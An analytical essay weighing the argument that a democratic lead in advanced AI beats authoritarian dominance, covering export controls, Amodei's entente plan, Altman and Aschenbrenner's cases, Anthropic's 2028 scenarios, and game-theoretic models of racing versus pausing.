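# The argument that authoritarian AI dominance would be worse than Western hegemony

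## The hegemony charge and the reply to it

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Many people in American technology and policy circles want the United States and its allies to pull ahead of China in advanced AI and stay there, a policy called lead-seeking below. Critics in the West, in developing countries and in the Chinese state press object that this amounts to hegemony, meaning one state's or bloc's power to set the terms on which all others live, with or without their consent. In the usual defence, called the comparative-risk reply below, supporters grant that such power is dangerous but argue that some country is going to lead, and that a democratic leader, whatever its faults, is less dangerous than an authoritarian one.

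### What it means to lead

People measure an AI lead in different ways, which can give different results. The most common measure is how many months pass before a rival's best model matches yours. *2028* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put the best US systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones and urged policies that would extend that lead to between 12 and 24 months.

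Another measure is compute, the advanced chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad* puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at roughly 75 percent, China's at about 15 percent and everyone else's at 10, but cautions that these figures probably understate China's share. Anthropic also considers how widely a country uses AI at home and how much of the world relies on its products. It concedes that China could make up for weaker models by deploying them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

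The main tool for keeping the lead is export controls, the US and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They work because American and allied firms make the best chips and the machines that produce them, so a ban on sales limits how much compute Chinese developers can get. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip company, produces 4 percent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, which is a reason for caution about its assessments of them. Anthropic itself says the controls leak, and Washington has also relaxed them. Analytics India Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Calls Exporting AI Chips to China a National Security Risk* describes rule changes that made some sales of advanced chips to China possible.

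A lead of several months does not yet give the leader power over its rivals. That takes a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares a nation three years behind in AI to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. That gap is longer than the 12 to 24 months his company hopes for, but a shorter one could come to matter as much if AI speeds up its own development. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks questions that the word "lead" tends to hide: which capabilities is the leader ahead on, by how much and for how long, and by what steps does a better model turn into military domination?

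### Gain the lead, then share

A lead-then-share strategy is a plan to gain a lead in AI, then offer others its benefits in return for accepting a settlement. The best-known version is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He calls it the entente strategy, after the title of a then-forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute.

The plan starts with a coalition of democracies that secures its own supply chain, builds powerful AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This should give the coalition a clear advantage, even if only a temporary one. The coalition uses the advantage to gain military superiority (Amodei's "stick") while offering the benefits of AI (his "carrot") to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. He likens the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American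 programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries accept, the remaining adversaries have fewer allies and face a stronger opponent, until they are better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain.

The incentive on offer is very large if Amodei is right about the technology. His goal is for poor countries to be substantially healthier five to ten years after powerful AI arrives than rich countries are today, and he calls 20 percent annual growth in the developing world a dream scenario. Politically, his best case is an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved and to Francis Fukuyama's idea of a final triumph of liberal democracy. One of the main fears in this debate is lock-in, a political or moral order that technology makes so durable that later generations cannot change it. A permanent victory raises that fear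 even if the right side wins.

Corr (2025), a sympathetic reader, suggests terms for Amodei's plan in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*. Beijing would receive AI-enhanced goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then break through Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would push through democratic reforms themselves. Corr thinks this could work if the democracies hold "a monopoly over the most powerful forms of AI", which he recommends.

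Amodei's later versions of the argument are softer in tone. In June 2026 he described a coalition of sovereign states, each keeping "full authority over its own affairs", that any country could eventually join by meeting its standards, including a refusal to use AI for mass repression. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety work could catch up. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he still insists that no slowdown may let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he still wants chips kept from China.

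A coalition somewhat like the entente, Pax Silica, has existed since December 2025. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes it as a US-led coalition binding together chips, compute and critical minerals. Howell (2026), in *Pax Silica*, traces the idea behind it to Amodei's 2024 essay, but the similarity between the two plans is weak evidence that one led to the other.

### The charge

Critics object first to who writes the rules. Amodei says that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, but most states would have no say in those terms. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, argues that an AI-assisted biological weapon or a runaway system would harm members and non-members alike, yet the June essay leaves governance to a closed group and mentions developing countries only once, as recipients of benefits that the group might choose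 to hand out. He holds that people who must comply with rules should have some part in shaping them, and adds that a coalition of democracies has a special problem because its claim to authority rests on this same principle. Howell calls Pax Silica a vehicle for vassalage and warns that Washington applies the label "hostile" so freely that a country such as South Africa or Spain could be cut off for defying it. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, says that Amodei's September proposal would uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

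The offer to join the coalition also bothers people, because a country can have good reason to accept it and still end up worse off than if the coalition had never formed. Suppose a country gains *b* by joining but loses *c* by living under terms that others wrote, and loses *d* if it stays outside, without chips or the best models. Compared with a world that has no coalition, joining leaves the country at *b* − *c* and refusing leaves it at −*d*, so it joins whenever *b* + *d* is greater than *c*. If *b* is 5, *c* is 8 and *d* is 6, the country joins and ends up 3 points worse off than if there were no coalition. We can conclude from its decision only that refusing was worse. Amodei wants the coalition to raise both *b* − *c* and *d*, making it ever more attractive to be inside and "less and less attractive to be outside".

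A defender can answer that *b* would be far larger than *c*. If the coalition really brings cures for most diseases and a doubling of incomes every few years, the offer is a good one however badly outsiders fare. That is a fair answer, but under a lead-then-share strategy the coalition shares only after it has gained a decisive advantage. It could then reduce the benefits or tighten the terms, and nobody outside could hold it to the original promise.

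Most countries would bargain from a weak position even before anyone gained such an advantage. Anton Leicht, interviewed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects that by default countries without their own frontier models will bear the risks of AI and get few of its benefits. An article at Just Security argues that dependence on foreign AI exposes a country to coercion in a way that dependence on foreign oil usually did not for most countries. The United States would probably lead the coalition, and Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* reviews its record, from Vietnam to the seizure of Venezuela's president, and asks why anyone should trust it with this much power.

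Amodei's talk of sovereign states and open membership weakens the charge but doesn't fully answer it, because hegemony in the sense above depends on who sets the terms, and countries can consent to a hegemon.

### The reply and its six premises

Few defenders spend much effort denying any of this. They ask what happens otherwise. Amodei gives the plainest form of the reply in half a sentence, "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate", from which he concludes that democracies need the upper hand. Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Anthropic as a company, have put the case in their own ways. Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

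1. Somebody will lead in advanced AI.
2. The lead will confer lasting power.
3. An authoritarian leader would use that power very badly.
4. A democratic leader would use it better.
5. Seeking the lead makes the better result more likely, at an acceptable cost.
6. No third option does better.

The claim that "somebody will lead" supports the argument only if some country will get far enough ahead for its politics to matter to everyone else, and rivals will not agree to prevent it. It is close to a truism that some country's models will be the best in any given month, and that is not enough for the argument.

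The claim about lasting power rests mostly on a feedback loop in which each generation of AI helps build the next. Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that this may give the front-runner a runaway advantage. Anthropic's own paper is somewhat at odds with this claim. It warns against the word "race" because the contest may continue without either side conclusively winning. If so, a lead gives influence only while it lasts, which is much less than the permanent dominance implied by an "eternal 1991".

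The two premises about how the leaders would behave account for most of the argument's emotional force. Amodei argues that repression has always needed people willing to carry it out, and that AI could remove that need for an authoritarian leader. If such a leader also had power over other countries, he sees a possible global totalitarian dictatorship. The first fear is about people living under the regime and the second is about everybody else. Current Affairs questions the step from one to the other, since a government can be harsh at home without threatening its neighbours. Amodei is more guarded about democratic leaders than his critics tend to allow. He ranks democracies second among the actors to worry about, after the Chinese Communist Party, and compares them to an immune system that can turn on the body. His premise is only that they would be better than authoritarian leaders, which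 leaves open that they could still be bad.

The premise about seeking the lead holds only if the policy raises the chance of a democratic lead by more than a little, which it may not do if a rival feels threatened and speeds up too. Any extra danger from hurrying also counts against the policy. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the entente a "suicide race" because he expects the winner to lose control of what it builds. Finally, the reply has to show that seeking the lead is better than every alternative, including an agreement between the United States and China to hold back together.

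### Why ranking two outcomes does not settle the policy

Premises 3 and 4 only rank a world under a democratic leader above a world under an authoritarian one. Anyone who wants to recommend a policy also has to show how likely each world is, how the policy would change those odds, and how good the other possible worlds are.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. It scores four outcomes from 0 to 100 and gives each a probability under three policies.

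| Outcome | Score | Seek the lead | An alternative that mostly works | An alternative that mostly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic bloc dominates | 60 | 50% | 15% | 20% |
| An authoritarian state dominates | 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Nobody dominates | 80 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| People lose control of AI | 0 | 30% | 15% | 20% |
| Expected score | | 39 | 51 | 25 |

Democratic dominance scores six times as high as authoritarian dominance throughout this table, so anyone using it accepts premises 3 and 4 with some conviction. Lead-seeking still does worse than an alternative that mostly works, even though that alternative doubles the chance of an authoritarian victory, but it does much better than an alternative that mostly fails.

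The scores matter as much as the odds. The table treats a world that nobody dominates as the best of the four, and Amodei would probably object. He fears that a balance of power could leave the world in separate autocratic spheres, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing its own people, who would have no way to rise against it. If a world that nobody dominates scores 30 instead of 80, lead-seeking beats even the alternative that mostly works, by 34 to 26.

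## Three versions of the reply

Whether a world that nobody dominates should score 80 or 30 depends partly on why people want the lead. Supporters of the comparative-risk reply have at least three different goals. Some want democracies to win outright (the dominance version). Some only want to keep the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) from winning (the denial version). Others want a lead of a year or two, which they hope to use for safety work and to get better terms from Beijing (the leverage version). These versions rest on different premises, though the same writer often moves between them.

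Dominance requires an American lead so large that China cannot recover. Leverage requires a lead of perhaps 12 or 24 months that lasts for a while. Denial allows for even a Chinese lead, as long as it is too small to put other countries in Beijing's power. Parity would therefore achieve denial but not dominance or leverage.

### Winning outright

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published an op-ed in the Washington Post in July 2024 about who will control AI. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, quotes much of it. Altman offered two futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI and spread its benefits, and in the other, authoritarians use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option", he wrote. He warned that authoritarian governments with the lead could force companies to hand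 over user data and could build new cyberweapons. To prevent this he proposed a US-led coalition and four steps:

- stronger security, so that the coalition keeps its lead
- far more data centres and power plants
- a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment
- new ways of setting global norms, perhaps modelled on the organisation that manages internet domain names

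Altman's op-ed belongs with the dominance version because he leaves no room for parity, although he doesn't talk of ruling anybody and wants other countries to share in the technology. He cites Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner in AI will rule the world, and China's plan to lead by 2030. Those are good reasons to think that rivals want to win, but they don't show that one side has to win.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a much fuller argument the month before in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks billions of superintelligent AI systems, each much smarter than the best human scientists, could work on research and compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. A country one to three years ahead might then have an advantage like the US-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. A technological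 edge of 20 to 30 years let the coalition win that ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead against an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He expects the advantage to work even against nuclear weapons, because AI could help find submarines and mobile launchers and mass-produce missile interceptors.

From this he concludes that "the United States must win". He thinks China could well catch up by building power plants faster and stealing American algorithms. A dictator with superintelligence might then rule forever, because robot soldiers and police would not stage a coup. A safety treaty "seems fanciful" to him because any government that takes AI seriously enough to want one would also see that a lag of a few months could become permanent, which would give each side a strong reason to cheat.

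Anyone who argues this way has to defend demanding versions of all six premises. The hardest to defend is probably the fourth, that a democratic leader would use its power better, because no other country could check that power. Aschenbrenner says he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, so he puts his faith in "error correction, experimentation, competition". He admits that anyone with superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. But a decisive advantage ends competition between countries, so his reasons for liking democracy are also reasons to worry about a single winner. He could answer that a democracy would at least keep correcting itself from within.

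*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the fifth premise, that seeking the lead helps. It argues that talk of a national security contest makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. This is plausible, since officials in Beijing can read his essay, but hard to test, because the two countries might have raced anyway.

Altman restated his choice in 2026, but its terms have changed somewhat. In July he was still setting democracies against authoritarians, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, which observed that his plan to export American AI to friendly states also describes OpenAI's market. By August he was asking on a podcast whether the world was heading for "AI authoritarianism or liberty". News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reported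 that he now worried about any single company or government controlling AI. In September he wrote of "walking a narrow middle path" between losing control of AI and letting one country or one lab gather outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He also told an Indian podcaster that it would be "very unstable" if one person, company or country became far more powerful than everybody else, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy" In The US*.

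Taken literally, that includes the United States, so Altman now seems to want the kind of third option he ruled out in 2024. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he has talked with the White House about building tools the government could use to slow AI down if it needs to. But OpenAI still keeps its best models closed, and Altman has an interest in sounding pluralist because many people think his company is too powerful.

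### Keeping the CCP from winning

Denial is the easiest version to defend because its supporters need to show only that a CCP far ahead in AI would gain great and lasting power and would use it very badly. Because they can accept a world in which nobody leads, they don't need to show that somebody is bound to lead or that Washington can be trusted with dominance.

Bauschard comes close to this position. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, and he wants democracies to keep enough capability to deter aggression and defend themselves. He doesn't accept that this requires an overwhelming advantage, and he asks how China would react if the United States got one. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* also uses the language of denial. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a "Chinese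 lead in AI would pose grave danger", which China's foreign ministry called fearmongering.

Wanting to deny China the lead doesn't by itself justify seeking a US lead. "China must not lead" implies "the United States must lead" only if one of them will lead, which is the first premise again. If a treaty or a balance of power could keep both from leading, the inference fails.

A better way to argue from denial to a lead is to treat the lead as insurance. No government can control the gap between two countries exactly, so one that aims for parity may end up behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese lead becomes dangerous at six months, and that the actual gap varies around the target in a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. A US government that aims for parity then has about a 16 percent chance of facing a dangerous Chinese lead. The chance falls to about 2 percent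 if it aims to be six months ahead, and to about 0.1 percent if it aims for 12. On these numbers, denial justifies a modest lead but gives almost no reason to want 24 months instead of 12. The calculation assumes that China doesn't speed up in response.

Chinese officials can reason the same way. If they too would feel endangered only by a rival's lead of more than *k*, any gap between −*k* and *k* is acceptable to both governments. If each government instead insists on a six-month lead, at least one will not get it. Both countries could therefore achieve denial at the same time, but not dominance or leverage.

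### A lead to bargain with

The most detailed case for leverage is *2028*, the paper that Anthropic published on 14 May 2026. It describes two scenarios for that year.

In the scenario Anthropic wants, Washington has tightened its controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and gaining. When an American lab makes a big advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the "breathing room" to set the rules. Every lab at the frontier is in the United States. American AI runs much of the world economy, while Chinese AI firms have few customers beyond a handful of autocracies. The lead attracts allies, who strengthen it, and Washington gains bargaining power over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

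In the scenario Anthropic fears, Washington leaves loopholes open or loosens its controls. Chinese labs smuggle in chips or use them in foreign data centres. They also copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to use faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers get further into critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba win customers in poorer countries with cheap systems that are good enough, and Beijing gains influence there.

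Anthropic's three policy aims follow from the contrast. The company wants the US government to close the gaps in the chip controls, punish and deter distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

The lead is supposed to allow time for caution. Anthropic argues that in a close contest companies would rush out models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a country two years ahead could give up some of its lead, perhaps by delaying for six months at the most dangerous moment, but a country two months ahead could not.

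This only works if the leader uses its lead to slow down. In Anthropic's good scenario, the lead is still growing in 2028 and nobody has slowed down. Several American labs would also be competing with one another at the frontier, and a lead over China wouldn't reduce that competition.

A lead is also supposed to help in negotiations. Anthropic holds that the prospects for productive talks "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also supports dialogue with Chinese experts on safety, though it puts the lead first. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily is therefore a little unfair when it complains, in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), that the company chose tougher measures over dialogue. But Anthropic gives little argument that China would be easier to deal with if it were far behind.

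Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner takes his precedent from nuclear technology, but he stresses that other countries, in return, accepted a nonproliferation regime that rested on American military power. He would offer China a similar deal once it was clear that the United States was going to win. China would accept limits on the technology and receive a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. But the nuclear bargain was mainly with countries that had no bomb. Aschenbrenner's own example of stable arms control between superpowers comes from the 1980s, when two roughly equal rivals each kept thousands of warheads and neither could gain much by cheating. He would reply that AI moves too fast for such a balance to hold.

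The promise of noninterference in his deal would also leave the CCP free to go on repressing people in China, a drawback he doesn't discuss. Fear for those people is a large part of the case against an authoritarian leader.

Anthropic objects that the word "race" wrongly implies a finish line, an objection that fits the goal of leverage better than the goal of dominance. But without a finish line, it's hard to say when to stop building the lead and start bargaining, and there will always be a case for waiting another year.

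The table shows how much of the six-premise argument each version requires.

| Premise | Dominance | Denial | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody will lead | Yes, by a decisive margin | No | Only that a useful lead is possible |
| 2. The lead gives lasting power | Yes | Yes, for a Chinese lead | Only power while the lead lasts |
| 3. An authoritarian leader would use it very badly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
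| 4. A democratic leader would use it better | Yes, even with no rival to check it | No | Yes, and it would bargain in good faith |
| 5. Seeking the lead helps, at an acceptable cost | Yes | Only if a lead is the chosen means | Yes, and the leader would use the time well |
| 6. No third option does better | Yes | Only if a lead is the chosen means | That an agreement made from ahead beats one made now |

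### How authors slide between versions

In February 2025, after the AI Action Summit in Paris, Anthropic published a statement with two aims in one sentence: that "democratic societies lead in AI", and that authoritarian countries do not use it to gain "global military dominance". The sentence joins these aims with "and", as if one came with the other. But parity might be enough to deny authoritarian countries dominance, whereas democratic leadership is a bigger demand.

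The goal shifts further in the 2028 paper. Anthropic begins its introduction with the need to "stay ahead" of authoritarian governments, writes of "the tools for AI dominance" a few paragraphs later, and makes the goal a "commanding lead" in the summary. The paper also describes the danger inconsistently. According to the introduction, loose controls could end with China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models are still slightly less capable than American ones. Someone who read only the introduction would think that the United States must either lead or follow, although the bad outcome in the paper is close to parity.

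Anthropic could answer that near-parity in models, combined with faster adoption, amounts to an overall Chinese lead, and in the scenario the balance of power does shift toward China. That view is coherent, but it implies that a good part of the danger comes from how fast each country adopts AI, which a target of a 12-to-24-month lead in model capability doesn't measure.

All three versions appear in the geopolitical section of Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants the leading powers to be democracies, but as a fallback he would accept firm safeguards against the use of AI for repression. In one respect the fallback is even less demanding than denial, since a powerful country could meet it by accepting limits on how it uses AI. But the plan that follows serves the larger aim. Members of his coalition would keep chips from adversaries, defend one another with AI-driven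 drones and cyberdefences, share intelligence, and coordinate on safety rules, drug approvals and job losses. If some regimes stay outside and still rely on repression, he wants democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them.

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this Cold War logic, which seems fair for the supply chain policy but less so for the open membership. Amodei also wants members to have safeguards against abuse by their own governments, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to government purchases of bulk personal data. He presents these as reforms the United States still has to make, so the coalition's most likely leader doesn't yet meet his standard.

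Vague words make the slide easy to miss. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that people who favour racing seldom use the term "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in 2014 for an advantage big enough "to achieve complete world domination". Amodei's phrase in 2024 was "robust military superiority". That could mean enough strength to deter an attack or enough to dictate terms, so someone who accepts the phrase in the milder sense may agree to the stronger one without realising it.

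Aschenbrenner makes the move in a single sentence: "If America and her allies fail to win this race, we risk it all." Failing to win includes a draw, so he needs a separate argument that a draw would be nearly as bad as a defeat. He argues that a tight race would drive both sides to drop their caution and would keep upsetting deterrence. That worry is serious, but it is about accidents and war, and most of it would also apply to a close race between two democracies, though they might find it easier to agree to slow down.

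### What the two scenarios leave out

In Anthropic's scenarios, tight controls come with a large American lead and loose controls with near-parity. But China could also catch up despite tight controls, or the United States could stay well ahead despite loose ones because it has more money and better models to build on.

Anthropic does argue against the possibility that China catches up anyway, since it sees little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will threaten the American lead in compute. Aschenbrenner, who also supports export controls, was less confident in 2024. He thought that the chips China could already make were good enough, and that electricity would limit the largest projects more than chips would. If he was right, tight controls affect the lead less than the contrast between the scenarios suggests. The fifth premise is mainly about how much the policy changes the lead, and two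 scenarios chosen as illustrations can't settle that.

The two scenarios also leave out several possible outcomes. In the bad scenario, China is a few months behind, which is close to the gap of "at least several months" that Anthropic reports for 2026. Anthropic can fairly say that the same gap will matter more when the models are more powerful. But neither scenario includes a lead of, say, nine months, and neither has China clearly in front, which is the outcome that the comparative-risk reply is supposed to address. The scenarios also omit the possibilities that the two governments agree to limits while they are close, that the leader loses control of its AI, and that Washington uses a commanding lead to bully its allies.

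Anthropic says the scenarios are hypothetical and meant to illustrate the effects of policy, so it would be unfair to demand a complete list. But it also recommends its policies as the way to "land in scenario one", which is persuasive only if the omitted outcomes are unlikely or worse. The most important omission is an early agreement. Anthropic has a reason to leave it out, because it believes talks go best from a large advantage, but that is one of the paper's least supported claims.

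ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* goes further and compares the company's papers to religious doctrine, with "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". The comparison is too harsh on the chip policy, because Anthropic gives evidence for it and admits that its estimates of the current lead are uncertain. It is fairer to the good scenario, where Anthropic takes for granted that Washington would use its advantage well.

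AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* raises the possibility that neither country will get far enough ahead for hegemony. A breakaway lead requires a breakthrough that the leader can keep to itself, and there may not be one. Without one, the two countries could stay within months of each other under either of Anthropic's policies. Someone who wants only denial could accept that, as long as Beijing didn't gain a decisive edge another way, such as through faster adoption.

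## Whether somebody must lead

People rarely question the premise that somebody will lead in advanced AI. It sounds obvious, partly because it bundles together four claims:

- Somebody will build advanced AI sooner or later.
- It will happen soon.
- No agreement can delay it.
- One country or company will end up clearly ahead of the others.

The comparative-risk reply depends mostly on the last two, but people usually give evidence for the first two. Fast progress in AI makes it likely that somebody will build very powerful systems, and soon. It doesn't show that governments couldn't agree to slow the work down. The United States and the Soviet Union built hydrogen bombs within a few years of each other, and about a decade later they agreed to stop testing them in the open air. Fast progress also doesn't show that anybody will be clearly ahead, since rivals can all move fast.

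Evidence for one claim can count against another. If dozens of organisations can build advanced AI, delay is harder because an agreement has to bind all of them, but it is also less likely that any one of them will be far ahead.

### Why a pause looks hopeless

Companies expect enormous profits from AI and governments expect military power. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that an American moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute cited a plan by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

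Many groups are also trying to build general AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 such projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one may decide for everybody. Most of those projects had no chance of reaching the frontier, though, so the count is a better measure of ambition than of how many developers an agreement would need to cover.

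The usual conclusion is that a country that holds back only hands the lead to a rival. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he added that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". His remark to a House committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this", reported in Yeni Safak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, is a short form of the comparative-risk reply.

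Bessent's remark is a good argument against pausing alone if he is right about China. Whether it is also an argument against an agreement depends on why China won't pause. If Beijing would refuse any terms, there is nothing to negotiate, but if it won't pause because Washington won't, each government is waiting for the other. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a case for talks from the think tank Center for American Progress, notes that Bessent assumed China would refuse, and that his calculation might change if China cooperated, though it might not. By November he was preparing to advance a dialogue with Beijing on shared AI risks, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), so he evidently doesn't think China will refuse everything.

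Sceptics have reasons to expect refusal or cheating. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Communist Party members would make sure nobody in China obeyed the limits, and compares this to German conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control. It adds that China is behind in important areas and so gains if everybody else slows down. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* raises almost the opposite worry, that Beijing might not pause while American firms held a lead. Both could be right, since a pause would help China catch up if it cheated but keep it in second place if it complied. The Australian article also raises the question of whether Washington would accept a freeze if it couldn't verify Beijing's compliance. It probably wouldn't, but that is a reason to find out what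 each side could check.

### When a rival's refusal is a reason to build

Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, tests the "they won't stop, so we can't" argument with simple games. Two players each decide whether to build a powerful technology. A player who builds gives up 1 point, and a player who builds alone takes 10 points from the other. But if anybody builds, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both players lose 10 points and nobody wins anything.

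Grace works out the results when *p* is 0, 50 and 100 percent. The same payoffs give an answer for everything in between:

- A player who builds alone expects 9 − 20*p*, while two players who both hold off get 0. Against a rival that holds off, building therefore pays only if *p* is below 45 percent.
- If both build, each expects −1 − 10*p*, while a player who holds off alone gets −10. Against a rival that builds, building pays if *p* is below 90 percent.

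| Chance that building ends in catastrophe | Best choice if the rival holds off | Best choice if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold off | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold off | Hold off |

Bessent's claim that the United States must build because China won't hold off is right only when the risk is between 45 and 90 percent. Below 45 percent, the United States would want to build whatever China did, so China's refusal isn't the real reason. Above 90 percent, China's refusal doesn't justify building. Between 45 and 90 percent, neither country would want to break a mutual pause as long as it trusted the other to keep it. Even below 45 percent, both countries do better if both hold off than if both build, but each would gain by cheating, so they would need a way to detect it.

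These percentages come from invented payoffs, and Grace points out that human extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of research. If the catastrophe takes 100 points from each player instead of 10, the lower threshold drops from 45 percent to about 8. The upper one stays at 90, because a country that holds off alone still suffers the catastrophe its rival causes. Someone who takes the risk from AI seriously, but doesn't think disaster nearly certain, should therefore expect the right choice to depend on what the other side does across a very wide range of probabilities. In the game, a second builder adds no danger. If two hurried projects are riskier than one, the upper threshold falls too.

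Grace also gives an example in which a rival is certain to race and the best reply is still to go slowly. Unsafe AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. A player who puts everything into safety gives up any chance of being first, but half of that safety work also makes the rival's AI safer. In her model, that benefit outweighs a 50 percent chance of winning. However, she assumes that a rival with safe AI has only a 5 percent chance of using it badly. People who fear the CCP would put that number far higher, which can change the best reply. In this example, whether to race therefore depends on the third premise, about how an authoritarian leader would behave.

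How close the contest is also matters. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might well run, but two runners who start level should want to call the race off. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the closer the United States and China are to each other, the less they should race.

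Roussel and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Their model, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares the gap between two countries, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. They assume a 15 percent risk of catastrophe from racing. When the cost of losing control is high enough, both countries pause out of self-interest. At somewhat lower costs, they may pause only if they trust each other, or the leader may pause while the other races to catch up. But the temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level.

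The two results are compatible because Goldstein and Salib ask how much both countries would gain from a truce, while Roussel and colleagues ask what each would do without one. Near parity, an agreement may be most valuable and also hardest to keep without outside checks. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but their finding about parity is awkward for that campaign.

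### Technologies that countries held back

Governments have restrained dangerous technologies before, with mixed results. President Nixon gave up American offensive biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, and most countries later joined the 1972 convention that bans them. Armies could give up these weapons fairly easily because they act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the side that uses them. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is the best precedent for people who expect China to cheat, and it shows the risk of a treaty that relies on trust instead of inspections.

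Human reproductive cloning looks more encouraging. Scientists announced the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. There is no binding worldwide ban, but many countries passed their own laws. Cloning animals often fails or produces sick offspring, most people find the idea of cloning a human repugnant, and a scientist who tried it would probably lose their career. Grace also cites a researcher in China who went to prison for editing the genes of human babies. She thinks countries are passing up a competitive advantage here without any formal coordination. That may be true of genetic enhancement, but a clone takes twenty years to grow up and gives its country no obvious power over others, whereas AI brings advantages much sooner.

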